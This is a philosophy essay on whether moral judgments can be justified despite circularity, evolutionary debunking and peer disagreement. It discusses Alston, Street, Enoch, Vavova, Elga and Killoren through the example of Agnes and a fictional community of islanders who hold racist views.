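A coherentist would say that this way of looking for circles is mistaken. She thinks beliefs become justified together, by fitting into a system in which they support one another, rather than in a line from premise to conclusion. Agnes's belief that her principle accounts for a verdict is part of that system, so it doesn't need to be justified in advance. Scarfone himself grants that if we object to coherentism because it has no fixed starting point, we are assuming the truth of foundationalism, the rival view that some beliefs are justified without support from others.

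The coherentist isn't making a logical blunder, but she does have to explain why coherence justifies anything. Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe how hard it is even to say what mutual support between moral beliefs is. One might say that two beliefs support each other if the truth of either makes the other more probable, but many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, in which case their probability is already one and can't rise. One might say instead that some of the beliefs explain others or provide arguments for them, but false beliefs can be related in all these ways too.

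*Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II* (Szutta 2013), a Polish defence of the method, discusses another of Richard Brandt's arguments against relying on coherence alone. Brandt imagines reversing Agnes's way of settling conflicts, so that she always keeps the belief she is less confident in. She would then keep her principle that lying is always wrong and give up her much firmer judgment that she ought to lie to the man with the knife. Continuing this way, she might well reach an equally coherent set of beliefs, but it is hard to see how it could be justified. Something besides coherence must therefore favour her actual equilibrium, presumably that the judgments she was confident in were more credible to begin with.

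Szutta accepts this and argues that the method is not viciously circular if considered judgments have at least a little credibility of their own. Kauppinen and Hirvelä also think that the best version of the method includes this assumption. Coherence can then add to that credibility, as agreement did for the witnesses to the robbery. That seems the right answer to the charge of circularity, but it means giving up pure coherentism. We also need a reason to think that considered judgments have any credibility before we compare them. People often try to provide one by pointing to the senses.

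### Perception, memory and induction

Alston looks for a way to test sense perception without relying on it and cannot find one. A camera could record whether there was a goldfinch at the window, but someone would have to look at the photograph. A very advanced ecology might let us infer that a goldfinch must have been there, but it would rest on people's observations. Perception helps us make successful predictions, but we have to look to see whether they come true. Different observers usually agree, but we have to listen to what they say. Alston doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible argument, but he thinks it plausible that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are in the same position. Someone who argues that her memory has usually been right has to remember the occasions. Someone who argues that induction will work in future because it has worked in the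 past is using induction.

According to the parity reply, we should not give up our moral beliefs merely because we cannot vindicate moral judgment without using it. We cannot vindicate perception without using it either, and nobody gives up believing in goldfinches for that reason. Huemer's defence of intuition relied on a similar comparison. Szutta adds that people trusted their eyes long before anyone had a theory of vision, and that the theory itself depended on what people had seen.

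This is a good reply to anyone who objects to moral judgment only because its defence is circular, but defenders of much less respectable sources can use it too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later book in which Alston admits that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its track record can show this. We would still want to know whether we can reasonably trust it. Alston also defended mystical perception, in which people seem to be aware of God, partly by arguing that its defence is no more circular than that of the senses. Loginov criticises this argument and distinguishes the demand for outside support from the objection that ordinary perception allows one person to test what another claims to perceive. The islanders could use the parity reply as well, so we need to know whether moral judgment resembles perception in more than the circularity of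 its defence.

### Do moral judgments have similar checks?

We use perception to check perception, so these checks cannot prove without circularity that perception is reliable. They still matter because perception could have failed them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, we would form masses of inconsistent beliefs and so would not think it reliable. In Agnes's original test, by contrast, even random answers could have scored 20 out of 20 if she had used the same answers to mark them.

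One such check comes from having several senses. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight, and sight and touch work so differently that they are unlikely to share a fault. Similarly, a person can compare her moral principles with her sympathy for a victim, or with how an act looks from the victim's position. The islander noticed a conflict of this kind when she felt that killing a child would be wrong. But the same teachers had shaped both her principles and her sympathies. She also had to decide which to trust, and she attributed the feeling to squeamishness. We know how water bends light, so we can test our explanation of the stick by predicting how it will look from another angle, but the islander had no comparable test of her explanation.

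Predictions are another check. The philosopher D. W. Haslett, whose objections Szutta discusses, argues that science moves in a spiral, not a circle, because a theory that starts from some observations predicts others and gains support when those predictions are correct. Szutta replies that an ethical theory is meant to evaluate actions, so its failure to predict events is no objection. That is fair, but a moral principle can still fail on a new case, as Agnes's first principle did with the man with the knife. She might test her principles more severely by basing them on half her judgments and trying them on the other half. Szutta thinks that Daniels's independence constraint, which requires a similar division, is artificial and leaves us with a worse theory because it makes us ignore relevant judgments. But a forecaster accepts the same drawback when she sets aside some of her records to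 test a formula.

The more serious difficulty is that Agnes's principle predicts only what she will judge. An astronomer's theory likewise predicts only what she will see, but what she sees depends on the sky as well as on her training. If a community taught its children false tables of eclipses, the children would still see an ordinary sun on the day of a predicted eclipse. The islanders teach their children that outsiders do not matter, and when the children consider a new case about an outsider, it seems to them that he doesn't matter. The comparison with astronomy holds only if moral truth affects what seems right to people in some way that their upbringing cannot wholly suppress. It may, but the islanders' critics would need to show that it does.

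Observers also agree with one another. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green has a set of cards that all look the same to him. He numbers the backs, shuffles the cards, and asks several people separately to sort them by colour. When he turns the cards over, everyone has put the same numbers in the same piles. This is good evidence that they can see a difference he cannot, and he did not have to trust his own colour vision to get it.

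A moral version of this experiment is difficult to construct. An islander could describe new cases to outsiders and find that they agree about which acts are wrong. But her neighbours would also agree with one another about those cases, and their answers would differ from the outsiders'. Agreement within each group shows that its members are responding to some real difference between the cases, such as the victim's ancestry or how much he suffers. That is enough with the cards, because the question was only whether there was a difference to see. In the moral experiment, both groups may see the same differences but disagree about which ones matter.

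Moral judgment has counterparts to all three checks, but they are worse at detecting errors that a whole community shares. We therefore have less evidence that moral judgment is reliable than we have for eyesight. Moral beliefs may still be warranted, though. Nobody else can feel a person's headache, yet introspection normally entitles her to believe that she has one.

### Being entitled and having shown

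Alston thinks philosophers have exaggerated the harm done by epistemic circularity because they confuse being justified in a belief with justifying it. A person can tell from a colleague's manner that he is angry, and be justified in believing it, without being able to say which signs she noticed. If beliefs can be justified this way, a person can have justified perceptual beliefs before she has any view about the reliability of perception. Alston concludes that she could use those beliefs in a track-record argument and become justified in believing that perception is reliable.

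According to Alston, she still cannot have "full reflective assurance". To get it, she would have to show that she was justified in believing each premise of her argument, then each premise she used to show that, and so on. She would soon need the premise that perception is reliable, which would make her argument logically circular.

Cohen thinks that the track-record argument makes justification far too easy, as the coloured cards illustrate. One could prevent this by requiring a person to know that a source is reliable before she can learn anything from it. But if she can find out that it is reliable only by first learning some truths from it, she can never start. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has a completely satisfactory solution. Crispin Wright proposes that we have a default entitlement to take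 certain things for granted, such as that our senses are reliable, because otherwise we could not inquire into anything. Critics reply that this shows only that trusting our senses is practical, which a sceptic need not deny.

Philosophers don't have to settle this for Agnes to keep believing that the doctor was wrong to lie. If Alston is right that justification requires a source that is in fact reliable, Agnes may be entitled to her moral beliefs while the islanders are not entitled to theirs about outsiders. If people are entitled by default to trust their own moral judgment, the islanders presumably are too. Either way, Agnes has not shown that she is reliable, and scoring 20 out of 20 should not make her more confident.

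A person can also lose this kind of entitlement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Bergmann's view that once someone has a reason to doubt a source, she cannot remove the doubt with an argument that relies on that source. Suppose Agnes buys a flat to let and notices that she has begun to side with landlords in cases where she used to side with tenants. She now has a reason to distrust her judgment about deposits, and asking herself again whether the landlord may keep the deposit will not help. She can still use judgments that the doubt doesn't affect, such as those about what a borrower owes a lender. If she had a reason to doubt all her moral judgments, she would have none left to answer the doubt.

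## Can moral premises explain why our moral judgments would be reliable?

Agnes had reason to doubt one small part of her moral outlook and could rely on the rest. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that moral realists have reason to doubt almost all of their moral outlook.

Street starts from the observation that, across times and cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that a favour is a reason to do one in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun whoever did it. Hardly anyone makes the opposite judgments, though they are just as easy to state, and creatures who lived by them would have left few descendants. On Street's account, natural selection shaped basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, rather than finished moral beliefs. These tendencies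 then influenced the beliefs people formed once they could put the tendencies into words and question them. If humans had evolved more like lions, a man might feel that the circumstances called for killing another man's children, and their mother might not hold it against him. Street admits that this picture is speculative and argues only about what follows if it is roughly right.

A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If there is no relation, evolution could have led us to true moral beliefs only by a remarkable coincidence. Street doesn't think reflection can correct the errors, because if most of our values are mistaken, the values we use to assess the others are probably mistaken too.

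The realist might instead say that moral knowledge helped our ancestors to survive, as a long neck helped giraffes. Street thinks there is a better biological explanation. Someone who believes she should return favours gets more help from her neighbours, whether or not the belief is true. The belief works like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, by linking a circumstance to a useful response. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention moral truths.

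Street concludes that we should give up realism. If moral truth depends on our attitudes, we should expect them to roughly match it. But anyone who remains a realist still seems to face the coincidence, and upbringing can raise the same problem without any biology. If Agnes's parents taught her whatever moral views made her easy to live with, she may wonder why those views would be true.

### Survival as a third factor

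Enoch accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010) that realists owe an account of how people could have access to the truths they believe in. His own account doesn't require selection to have favoured moral beliefs because they were true. Two clocks in different houses can agree without affecting each other if both take the time from the same radio signal. Enoch looks for something that could connect our moral beliefs to the moral truth in a similar way, and proposes survival. The argument runs roughly as follows:

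1. Natural selection favoured evaluative beliefs that led our ancestors to do what promoted survival.
2. Survival is at least somewhat good.
3. So what these beliefs recommended tends to be at least somewhat good.
4. So selection pushed us towards evaluative beliefs that tend to be true.

A biologist could test step 1. Step 2 is a moral premise, and the conclusion depends on it. Survival is the "third factor" because it helps to explain both why we have the beliefs and why they are true. Creatures who valued survival lived to have children, and acts that promote it are to that extent good. Enoch has called this match between belief and truth a pre-established harmony without God. In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova mentions similar explanations that begin with different moral premises. Knut Skarsaune uses the premise that pain is bad, and Erik Wielenberg uses the premise that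 creatures like us have rights.

Even with its moral premise, Enoch's argument establishes fairly little. The premise that survival is somewhat good doesn't settle whether a landlord may keep a deposit, or what to do when one person can survive only at another's expense. Selection may have favoured suspicion of strangers because it kept people alive. The premise then implies that the suspicion had some good effects, but not that strangers deserved it. Enoch can accept this, since he expects reasoning to improve on our starting point. Whether it would depends on how many of our initial beliefs are sound, and on whether people use the sound ones to correct the others.

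### Whose premise?

Street objects that selection would have given us the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true. Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, quotes a later paper in which Street calls such assumptions "trivially question-begging". Vavova compares them to the reply of a patient whose optometrist suspects he is colour-blind. The patient points at a chair and says that it is blue, that it looks blue to him, and that his colour vision must therefore be fine.

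Darwin thought that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". A philosopher in such a community could reason that selection had favoured beliefs that promote the hive's prosperity, that the hive's prosperity is at least somewhat good, and that her moral beliefs therefore tend to be true. If selection favours creatures who pursue some goal, it will often make them think the goal is good, so they will usually have the moral premise they need for this argument. This comes close to what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation.

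A third-factor explanation can fail for a particular belief, because a person can find that selection favoured a belief she now rejects. Vavova's example is racism. Suspicion of people who look different may have been adaptive, but most of us believe that racial discrimination is wrong. The explanation is much less likely to fail for the beliefs a person is surest of, since she will use those as premises.

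The islanders can give an explanation of the same kind. Suppose the founders let only the most committed families run the schools, so that the moral beliefs most useful to the cause were the ones that spread. An islander who discovers this in the archives might worry that her moral beliefs are true only by coincidence. She could then reassure herself:

1. Our history favoured moral beliefs that led people to promote the supremacy of our race.
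2. The supremacy of our race is at least somewhat good.
3. So what these beliefs recommended tends to be at least somewhat good.
4. So our history pushed us towards moral beliefs that tend to be true.

This argument has the same form as Enoch's, and step 1 is true in the story. Step 2 is false, but saying so is a moral judgment that the islander disagrees with.

Enoch's premise is much more modest than hers, and she probably accepts it, since she thinks it good that she and her neighbours survive. But for that reason it cannot show her that she is wrong about outsiders. A premise that could do so would have to include the claim that outsiders' survival is also good, and she would reject that.

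Perhaps both explanations could succeed if the islanders' word "good" referred to a different property from ours. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) discusses a reply by Williamson to Street that two communities with different senses of "good" might both state truths that do not depend on their attitudes. Clarke-Doane grants this but points out that someone who knew both sets of truths would still have to decide which to act on. Being perfectly reliable about what she calls "good" would not make an islander any less dangerous to outsiders.

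### Explaining reliability and showing it

Any explanation of why a source of beliefs is reliable has to assume something about its subject matter. For example, the explanation that selection favoured roughly true beliefs about cliffs and tigers, because people with false ones tended to fall or get eaten, assumes that there are cliffs and tigers. Vavova argues that if Street disallows every premise that comes from the source in question, her standard will also undermine perception, including the observations that support evolutionary theory. The result would be a general scepticism that doesn't depend on evolution.

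The charge of circularity is also weaker than it looks, because if Alston is right that people can have justified beliefs before they have any view of their own reliability, Agnes may use a substantive moral assumption without assuming her conclusion. She would still need to find the resulting explanation credible, but people's moral intuitions vary a great deal, even among those who share a long evolutionary history. If Agnes and her neighbour give opposite answers about landlords and deposits, the goodness of survival does not explain why either would be reliable on that question.

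Moral belief also differs from perception in how it is explained. Cliffs help to explain why people believe in cliffs, but on Enoch's account the goodness of survival does not help to explain why people believe that survival is good, because selection would have favoured that belief whether or not it was true. This does not refute the account, which was meant to do without such a connection. But it makes the support for the moral premise especially important, since the biology would look the same if the premise were false.

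Much of the dispute depends on whether we want to explain why our moral judgments are reliable or find out whether they are. If someone knows that her clock keeps good time and asks why, we can tell her that a radio signal sets it. If she suspects that the clock is an hour slow, this helps only if she has reason to think the signal is right. In Enoch's argument, the premise that survival is good plays the same role as the claim that the signal is right. A realist who already believes this premise can therefore explain why her moral beliefs would not be true merely by coincidence. I think that answers the accusation that she must regard her moral knowledge as a miracle, but it gives her very little evidence that she has moral knowledge.

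### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova argues that the sceptic fails whichever side is right about which premises are legitimate. She first asks why evolutionary influence should worry anyone. Selection favours fitness over truth in our beliefs about tigers too, but there the true beliefs are mostly the adaptive ones. To show that the influence on our moral beliefs is a problem, the sceptic also needs the premise that the true moral beliefs differ from the adaptive ones, which Vavova calls Gap. Gap is plausible. For example, it might be adaptive to have as many children as possible, but hardly anyone thinks it is a duty. However, this reason for accepting Gap relies on the moral belief that we have no such duty.

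If we may use moral beliefs in answering the sceptic, we can accept Gap, but we can also accept that pain is bad and survival is good, and notice that selection inclined us to believe both. We can then use these beliefs to look for mistakes among our other moral beliefs. If we may not use any moral beliefs, then for all we could say, morality might require people to throw themselves off cliffs, or it might require exactly what selection favours. We would have no grounds for accepting Gap, and so none for concluding that we are probably mistaken. Vavova compares this to being asked how likely it is that two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing when we know nothing about the contents of either.

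One objection is that people can recognise a bad method without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose someone who knows nothing about American history tries to find out who the nineteenth president was by drawing one of 45 presidents' names from a hat. She can work out that she has about a 2 per cent chance of being right without knowing who the nineteenth president was. Vavova replies that the person drawing does know something relevant, which is that the slip she draws is unconnected with the order of the presidents. The sceptic would need to know that natural selection is similarly unconnected with moral truth, and Vavova thinks nobody can know this while suspending all belief about right and wrong.

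The sceptic could instead argue that ours is very unlikely to be the correct moral code, since there are a great many coherent ones and at most one is correct. Vavova says that this argument makes no use of evolution, and that a similar one would threaten our beliefs about almost anything. It requires us to show that our moral beliefs are reliable, whereas the evolutionary argument was supposed to show that they are not. This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks that evolution gives us a new reason to doubt our moral beliefs. But anyone troubled by the older sceptical argument still needs an answer to it.

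Even if we keep some moral beliefs, we may find that many of our other moral judgments are unreliable. Suppose Agnes keeps the belief that a given pain matters equally whoever feels it, and learns that natural selection favoured concern for relatives and neighbours. She now has a reason to distrust many of her judgments about what she owes to people far away. Vavova replies that Agnes can correct those judgments, and perhaps she can, if the belief she kept is true.

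An islander can use the dilemma too. If she may keep some moral beliefs, she will keep the belief in supremacy and use it to correct herself. She might learn that selection gave people a tendency to pity any crying child, and conclude that this tendency explains why one of her neighbours once felt squeamish about killing a child. This correction would take her further from the truth. Vavova says explicitly that her dilemma does not vindicate our moral beliefs or show that we are reliable. If it succeeds, it removes one reason to think that we are unreliable, and it does the same for the islanders.

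### Moral premises and factual conclusions

Even if moral premises are legitimate here, it may seem odd to use one to support a claim about how well human minds work. Barber (2013), in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation*, argues that moral claims never count as evidence against scientific ones. If biologists report that fish suffer terribly when we catch them for food, someone who thinks it permissible to eat fish may have to reconsider. She could not reasonably reply that the studies are probably wrong because eating fish is permissible. Barber thinks her moral belief would not even tip the balance between two otherwise evenly matched theories.

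He explains this with an example. You want a pizza and think it would be sensible to go into town, where there is a pizzeria. Then you dimly remember someone telling you that it has closed. You cannot argue that the pizzeria must be open because the trip is sensible, since your only reason for thinking the trip sensible was that the pizzeria was open. Similarly, the belief that it is permissible to eat fish depends on the assumption that fish don't suffer much, so using that belief against the biologists would be circular.

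Barber says this explanation can cover every case only if realists treat general principles differently from verdicts about particular cases. A principle such as that pain is bad can be justified a priori, meaning without evidence from experience. A verdict about eating fish must get all its support from such principles together with the non-moral facts. If it had support of its own, it could count as evidence against what the biologists say. Barber imagines that God convincingly tells someone that eating fish is permissible, without saying why. She would then have evidence that fish don't suffer terribly. Since we don't treat our own verdicts as evidence about such facts, he concludes that they have no independent support. This would undermine reflective equilibrium as Agnes practised it, because she gave up a principle on the strength of her verdict about the man with the knife.

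The fish example is persuasive, but it is less clear that every moral judgment works the same way. Barber considers an infallible oracle who says that if a certain physical theory is correct, it is permissible to torture irritating neighbours. Several people suggested to him that examples like this give us reason to think the theory less probable. He disagrees, and suggests that anyone who trusted the oracle would be more likely to reconsider her moral views. Someone more certain that such torture is wrong than that the theory is correct may find this hard to accept.

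Barber does not discuss third-factor explanations, which use a moral premise to support the claim that our moral judgments are reliable. His asymmetry counts against using a moral premise to support a claim about human psychology, but a claim about reliability is only partly psychological. A psychologist with no moral views could record Agnes's answers to her 20 questions but could not mark them right or wrong. Barber's argument therefore leaves room for a moral premise to bear on how reliable Agnes is without being evidence about how her mind works.

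It does count against the more ambitious inference that, because we obviously know cruelty is wrong, human beings must have some faculty that detects moral truths. This inference uses a moral premise to support a claim about human psychology. If Barber is right, it is no better than inferring the state of a fish's nervous system from the ethics of eating fish. Similarly, if biologists discovered that selection had little to do with our belief that survival is good, Enoch could not answer that the belief is true and so selection must have favoured it.

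So the two parts of Enoch's argument need separate support. Biological evidence can show that selection favoured valuing survival, but it can't show that survival is good, and the moral premise that survival is good is no evidence of what selection favoured. If Agnes was 90 per cent sure of the moral premise before she heard about evolution, the explanation gives her no reason to be surer of it afterwards. She and the islander could read each other's archives and biology books, agree on step 1 of both arguments, and still disagree about step 2.

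## Does disagreement with the islanders give us reason to doubt ourselves?

Suppose a boat takes Agnes to the island, and she spends a year arguing with an islander called Greta. They find no matter of fact on which they disagree. Greta is as clever and patient as Agnes, and by the end of the year each has read everything the other has. Greta still thinks it permissible to kill people of certain ancestries, and Agnes still thinks it is wrong. On the way home, Agnes considers the following argument:

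1. Greta has thought about the question as carefully as Agnes has, and knows the same non-moral facts.
2. Leaving their dispute aside, Agnes has no reason to think that she is the better judge of the question.
3. Someone who disagrees with another person, and has no such reason to think herself the better judge, should lose confidence in her own answer.
4. So Agnes should lose confidence that the killings would be wrong.

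So far, Agnes has learned from the islanders only that coherence is weak evidence of reliability. That gives her no reason to think she is wrong about anything, but this argument is meant to give her one.

### The Equal Weight View

The third premise is plausible in everyday cases. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* describes one in which friends split a restaurant bill. One of them works out in her head that each person owes $35. Another, whom she has known for twenty years and who is just as good at mental arithmetic, gets $40. Until someone checks, she should not believe that the answer is $35.

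Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, calls the principle behind this verdict the Equal Weight View. On this view, we should give an epistemic peer's conclusions the same weight as our own. Elga counts someone as our peer on a question if, before either of us thought about it, we would have expected them to be as likely as we are to get it right.

Arithmetic supports the view. Suppose two people each get 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind right, and their errors are independent. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of the reverse is the same. So when they disagree, each is as likely to be right as the other. If one gets 90 per cent right and the other 60, the two probabilities are 0.36 and 0.06, and the better judge is right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements.

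These calculations start from truth ratios that do not depend on the disputed answer. The Equal Weight View therefore needs a rule, usually called independence, which requires us to set aside the dispute and our own reasoning about it when we judge who is more likely to be right. (This is different from Daniels's constraint on background theories.) Elga argues that without equal weight, someone could note each disagreement with an adviser, assume that the adviser had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that she was the better judge, which is absurd. That would be like Agnes marking her own 20 answers, then using them to mark Greta's.

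### Is Greta a peer?

Elga does not think the equal weight view requires us to suspend judgment on every controversial question, because we seldom regard our opponents on such questions as peers. McGlynn (2007) summarises Elga's example of Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education, but they also disagree about connected matters, such as whether human beings have souls and how important rights are. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is mistaken about much that bears on it. She therefore thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about abortion, and need not give Beth's view equal weight.

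The philosopher Sarah McGrath replies that such opponents usually agree about far more than they dispute. Ann and Beth both think slavery is abhorrent and hurting people for fun is wrong, which gives each of them some reason to trust the other on harder questions. Agnes and Greta have less in common. They agree about theft and promises among neighbours, but Greta thinks it permissible to enslave or hurt outsiders as well as kill them. If Elga's view is right for anyone, it is right for Greta, and she is not Agnes's peer on how to treat outsiders.

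But Agnes probably can't reach this conclusion while respecting independence. Greta's views about killing, enslaving and hurting outsiders all come from the principle that ancestry determines who counts. If Agnes sets aside only the question about killing, and counts Greta's views on the other two as errors, she is still relying on her own side of the dispute. If she sets aside every question that depends on the principle, only theft, promises and matters of fact remain, and Greta does about as well on those as Agnes does.

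She also couldn't learn much from those questions about who is right about outsiders. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* describes two people who share all their moral views except that one thinks consensual incest is wrong and the other thinks it is permissible. Since people who agree about everything else can disagree about this, their record on other questions is a poor guide to who is right about it.

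Agnes therefore has almost no basis for ranking Greta. The third premise of her argument is that she should lose confidence unless she has reason to think herself the better judge. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* defends a less demanding rule, that she should suspend judgment only if she has positive reason to think that her opponents are her peers, and her peers are fairly evenly divided. Sharing Greta's non-moral beliefs gives Agnes no positive reason to think Greta is her peer, just as learning that someone is good at arithmetic does not show that he is good at physics.

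This is a fair objection to the third premise, but it does not show that Agnes is the better judge. If she cannot estimate Greta's truth ratio without relying on disputed beliefs, she cannot estimate her own without them either. She may keep her confidence only if she was entitled to it before they met.

### Counting their errors against them

Kieran Setiya imagines people who share all our non-moral beliefs and are as intelligent as we are, but who think we should brutally kill the innocent for the pleasure of the many. He concludes that "we should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them, however numerous they are". One way to defend this is to treat their moral errors as evidence that they are bad judges. Killoren considers such an argument about people who find slavery permissible. It holds that slavery is obviously wrong, so their mistake is strong evidence that they are unreliable.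 Killoren worries that this is too easy, though he thinks we need not mind begging the question against defenders of slavery.

The argument breaks the independence rule, but breaking it sometimes seems reasonable. Suppose someone multiplies 376 by 215 and gets 80,840, while a friend who is normally just as good gets 2. As Killoren says, adapting an example from David Christensen, she should give the friend's answer no weight. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, thinks that neither Christensen nor Elga has satisfactorily explained cases where giving equal weight to an apparent peer seems wrong. But the multiplication case differs from Greta's. People who are multiplying competently do not get 2, and the friend would presumably withdraw the answer on checking it, whereas Agnes has watched Greta check her answer for a year and stand by it.

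Greta can use the same arguments against Agnes. She thinks Agnes is mistaken about many matters connected with killing outsiders, so she need not regard Agnes as a peer. She finds it obvious that ancestry determines who counts, and can treat Agnes's failure to see this as evidence that sentiment has damaged her judgment. Killoren points out that if two groups' intuitions routinely conflict, this may be evidence that both are unreliable, but it is hard to see how it could show that one is less reliable than the other. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* observes that dismissing opponents so easily also seems to deprive people of a means of correcting their own mistakes. Greta, for example, learns nothing from Agnes, who could have corrected hers.

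An externalist could say that if Agnes's moral beliefs are true, she has evidence against Greta that Greta does not have against her. But this reply relies on more than reflective equilibrium, since Greta's intuitions and their coherence support her beliefs just as much as Agnes's support hers. Setiya accepts something similar in *Knowing Right From Wrong*, where he holds that to resist the inference from disagreement to scepticism, we must reject accounts of moral knowledge based on intuition, coherence or reflective equilibrium.

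### Killoren's argument about slavery

Greta is imaginary, and merely possible disagreement can give us little reason to doubt ourselves. Someone could have disagreed with any belief, so if possible disagreement were enough to undermine a belief, we would have to suspend judgment about everything. Thomas Kelly notes an exception for people who face no opposition because they have killed their opponents. But many real people have found slavery permissible, and Killoren asks whether their intuitions should make us distrust our own.

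His baseline is again the coin toss, which gives us no reason to move from a confidence of 0.5 that an act is wrong. Killoren also assumes that we have no source of moral information other than intuition, so if intuition is no better than a coin, reasoning from moral principles is no better either. He makes this assumption because it raises the stakes. It also prevents us from settling a conflict between intuitions by consulting something else. The argument he considers runs roughly as follows:

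1. If intuition is better than a coin, some of my intuitions justify a confidence other than 0.5.
2. Other people's intuitions count for as much as mine unless I have a reason to discount them.
3. I have no reason to discount the intuitions of people whom I correctly regard as my peers or superiors.
4. Most of my peers and superiors, counting everyone who has ever lived, find slavery of the kind practised in the American South permissible.
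5. So if intuition is better than a coin, I should think it more likely than not that such slavery is permissible.

Killoren finds this conclusion unacceptable. Anyone who accepts the premises would have to give up on intuition, and he thinks the fourth premise is hard to refute. Slave-owners thought it wrong to enslave their own mothers but could not name a relevant difference between their mothers and their slaves. One might call this inconsistent, but most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one and wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop it, and many of them cannot name a relevant difference either. It is also hard to argue that slave-owners were ignorant of the facts, since they knew that slaves married and spoke English, and they saw cruelties that we can only imagine.

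The premise faces other objections. The population has grown so much since 1800 that most people who have ever had an intuition about slavery may have been against it. Slavery may also have seemed wrong to many who practised it for profit. *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* makes the more basic complaint that Killoren's argument gives weight to people merely because we don't know that they are not our peers. Killoren leaves the fourth premise undecided and rejects the third, which is his version of the Equal Weight View.

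Killoren's objection starts from an example in which an experimenter collects watches from tens of thousands of equally good watchmakers. The experimenter, who is not very good at guessing the time, makes a guess and searches for a watch that matches it. He then shows one of the makers her own watch, which reads 11:56, and the one he found, which reads 11:50. She should trust her own watch, even though the other maker is her equal. Similarly, suppose someone searches a crowd of ten thousand peers for ten who find slavery permissible, and introduces us only to them. We learn that at most 99.9 per cent of the crowd find slavery wrong, which gives us hardly any reason to doubt that it is. Killoren calls such encounters rigged, and restricts the Equal Weight View to encounters that are not.

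Elga's version may not need this restriction. The watchmaker knows beforehand that the second watch will match a bad guess, so she does not expect it to be as accurate as hers, however good its maker is.

Killoren, however, uses the idea more boldly. Imagine that genes determine whether slavery seems permissible. A disease kills everyone in Lisa's tribe who finds it permissible, and a different disease kills everyone in a distant tribe who finds it wrong. When Lisa visits the distant tribe, everyone tells her that slavery is permissible, but they would have said this even if only 1 per cent of the tribe had thought so before the disease. Their agreement therefore gives her little reason to change her mind. Killoren thinks her own intuition keeps whatever weight it had before, because the disease in her tribe let her survive with that intuition but did not determine which intuition she had.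 If biological or cultural selection has shaped different societies' intuitions in a similar way, we can discount those of distant slave-owners and keep our own.

Rick, who belongs to the other tribe, can reason the same way about Lisa. Killoren accepts that the two could agree on all the facts about how they came by their intuitions and still rationally disagree about slavery. So this defence would protect Greta's confidence as well as Agnes's.

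It also fits upbringing badly. If Lisa's tribe had caught the other disease, she would have died, not changed her mind, whereas if Greta's teachers had brought Agnes up, Agnes would probably think as Greta does. Killoren himself suggests that a peer's disagreement matters when it shows that we could easily have had different intuitions. Agnes learns something very like that when she finds out how the islanders teach their children.

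### Trusting other people's intuitions

Killoren lets Lisa treat her own intuitions differently from Rick's. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* contains an argument against any basic difference of this kind:

1. A person may rely on her own moral intuitions without first having evidence that they are reliable.
2. It makes no basic difference whether an intuition is hers or someone else's.
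3. So knowing that someone else has an intuition gives her as much initial reason to believe its content as having it herself would.
4. So when two people's intuitions conflict, and neither has further arguments or a reason to think the other more likely to be mistaken, both should suspend judgment.

The article calls such conflicts brute, because neither ignorance of the facts nor bad reasoning explains them. Agnes and Greta's conflict seems to be brute. The argument does not require Agnes to regard Greta as a peer, so Elga's reply does not answer it.

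The second premise is the most controversial. Richard Foley also argued from trust in oneself to trust in others, but he relied on evidence that other people are like us, since we learned our concepts from one another and have similar faculties. On his account, Agnes could stop trusting Greta where the two are not alike. In *The moral evil demons*, Wedgwood (2010) holds that what someone may rationally believe depends on her own mental states, so her intuitions have a different status from other people's beliefs. Agnes can base a belief directly on her own intuition, but she can only learn that Greta has a contrary one.

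The article answers Wedgwood with a case involving one person. Someone reads about a difficult trolley case, and diverting the trolley seems permissible to her. After a cigarette break, she rereads it just as carefully, and now diverting the trolley seems wrong. She now only remembers her first intuition, so on Wedgwood's view she may ignore it unless she has independent evidence that it was reliable. Yet it seems she should suspend judgment.

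Wedgwood gives an example that supports the opposite view. If he learned that he would one day admire the police for torturing suspects, he would expect his moral sense to get worse rather than doubt his present view. The article replies that he knows a lot about his present state of mind and nothing about what will change it, so he can reasonably suspect that something will go wrong later. Agnes could have said this about Greta when they first met, but she now knows Greta well.

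If remembered intuitions count, they do not seem to count only because they are one's own. The article supports this with an example based on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. Surgeons will transplant half of a dying woman's brain into a new body, and she knows that the resulting person will have a certain intuition. On one account of identity, that person will be her unless the surgeons also transplant the other half into a second body. It would be bizarre if news of a second operation gave her less reason to heed the intuition.

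This is a good reason to doubt that identity matters in itself, but the conclusion is hard to accept because it seems to require Agnes to suspend judgment about whether the islanders may kill outsiders. She could reply that if everyone's intuitions count, so do those of the people the islanders would kill, and most people would side with her. But then her confidence would depend on how many people agree with her, and the islanders could become the majority. She could instead reject the first premise, but she would then need another explanation of why she may trust her own intuitions.

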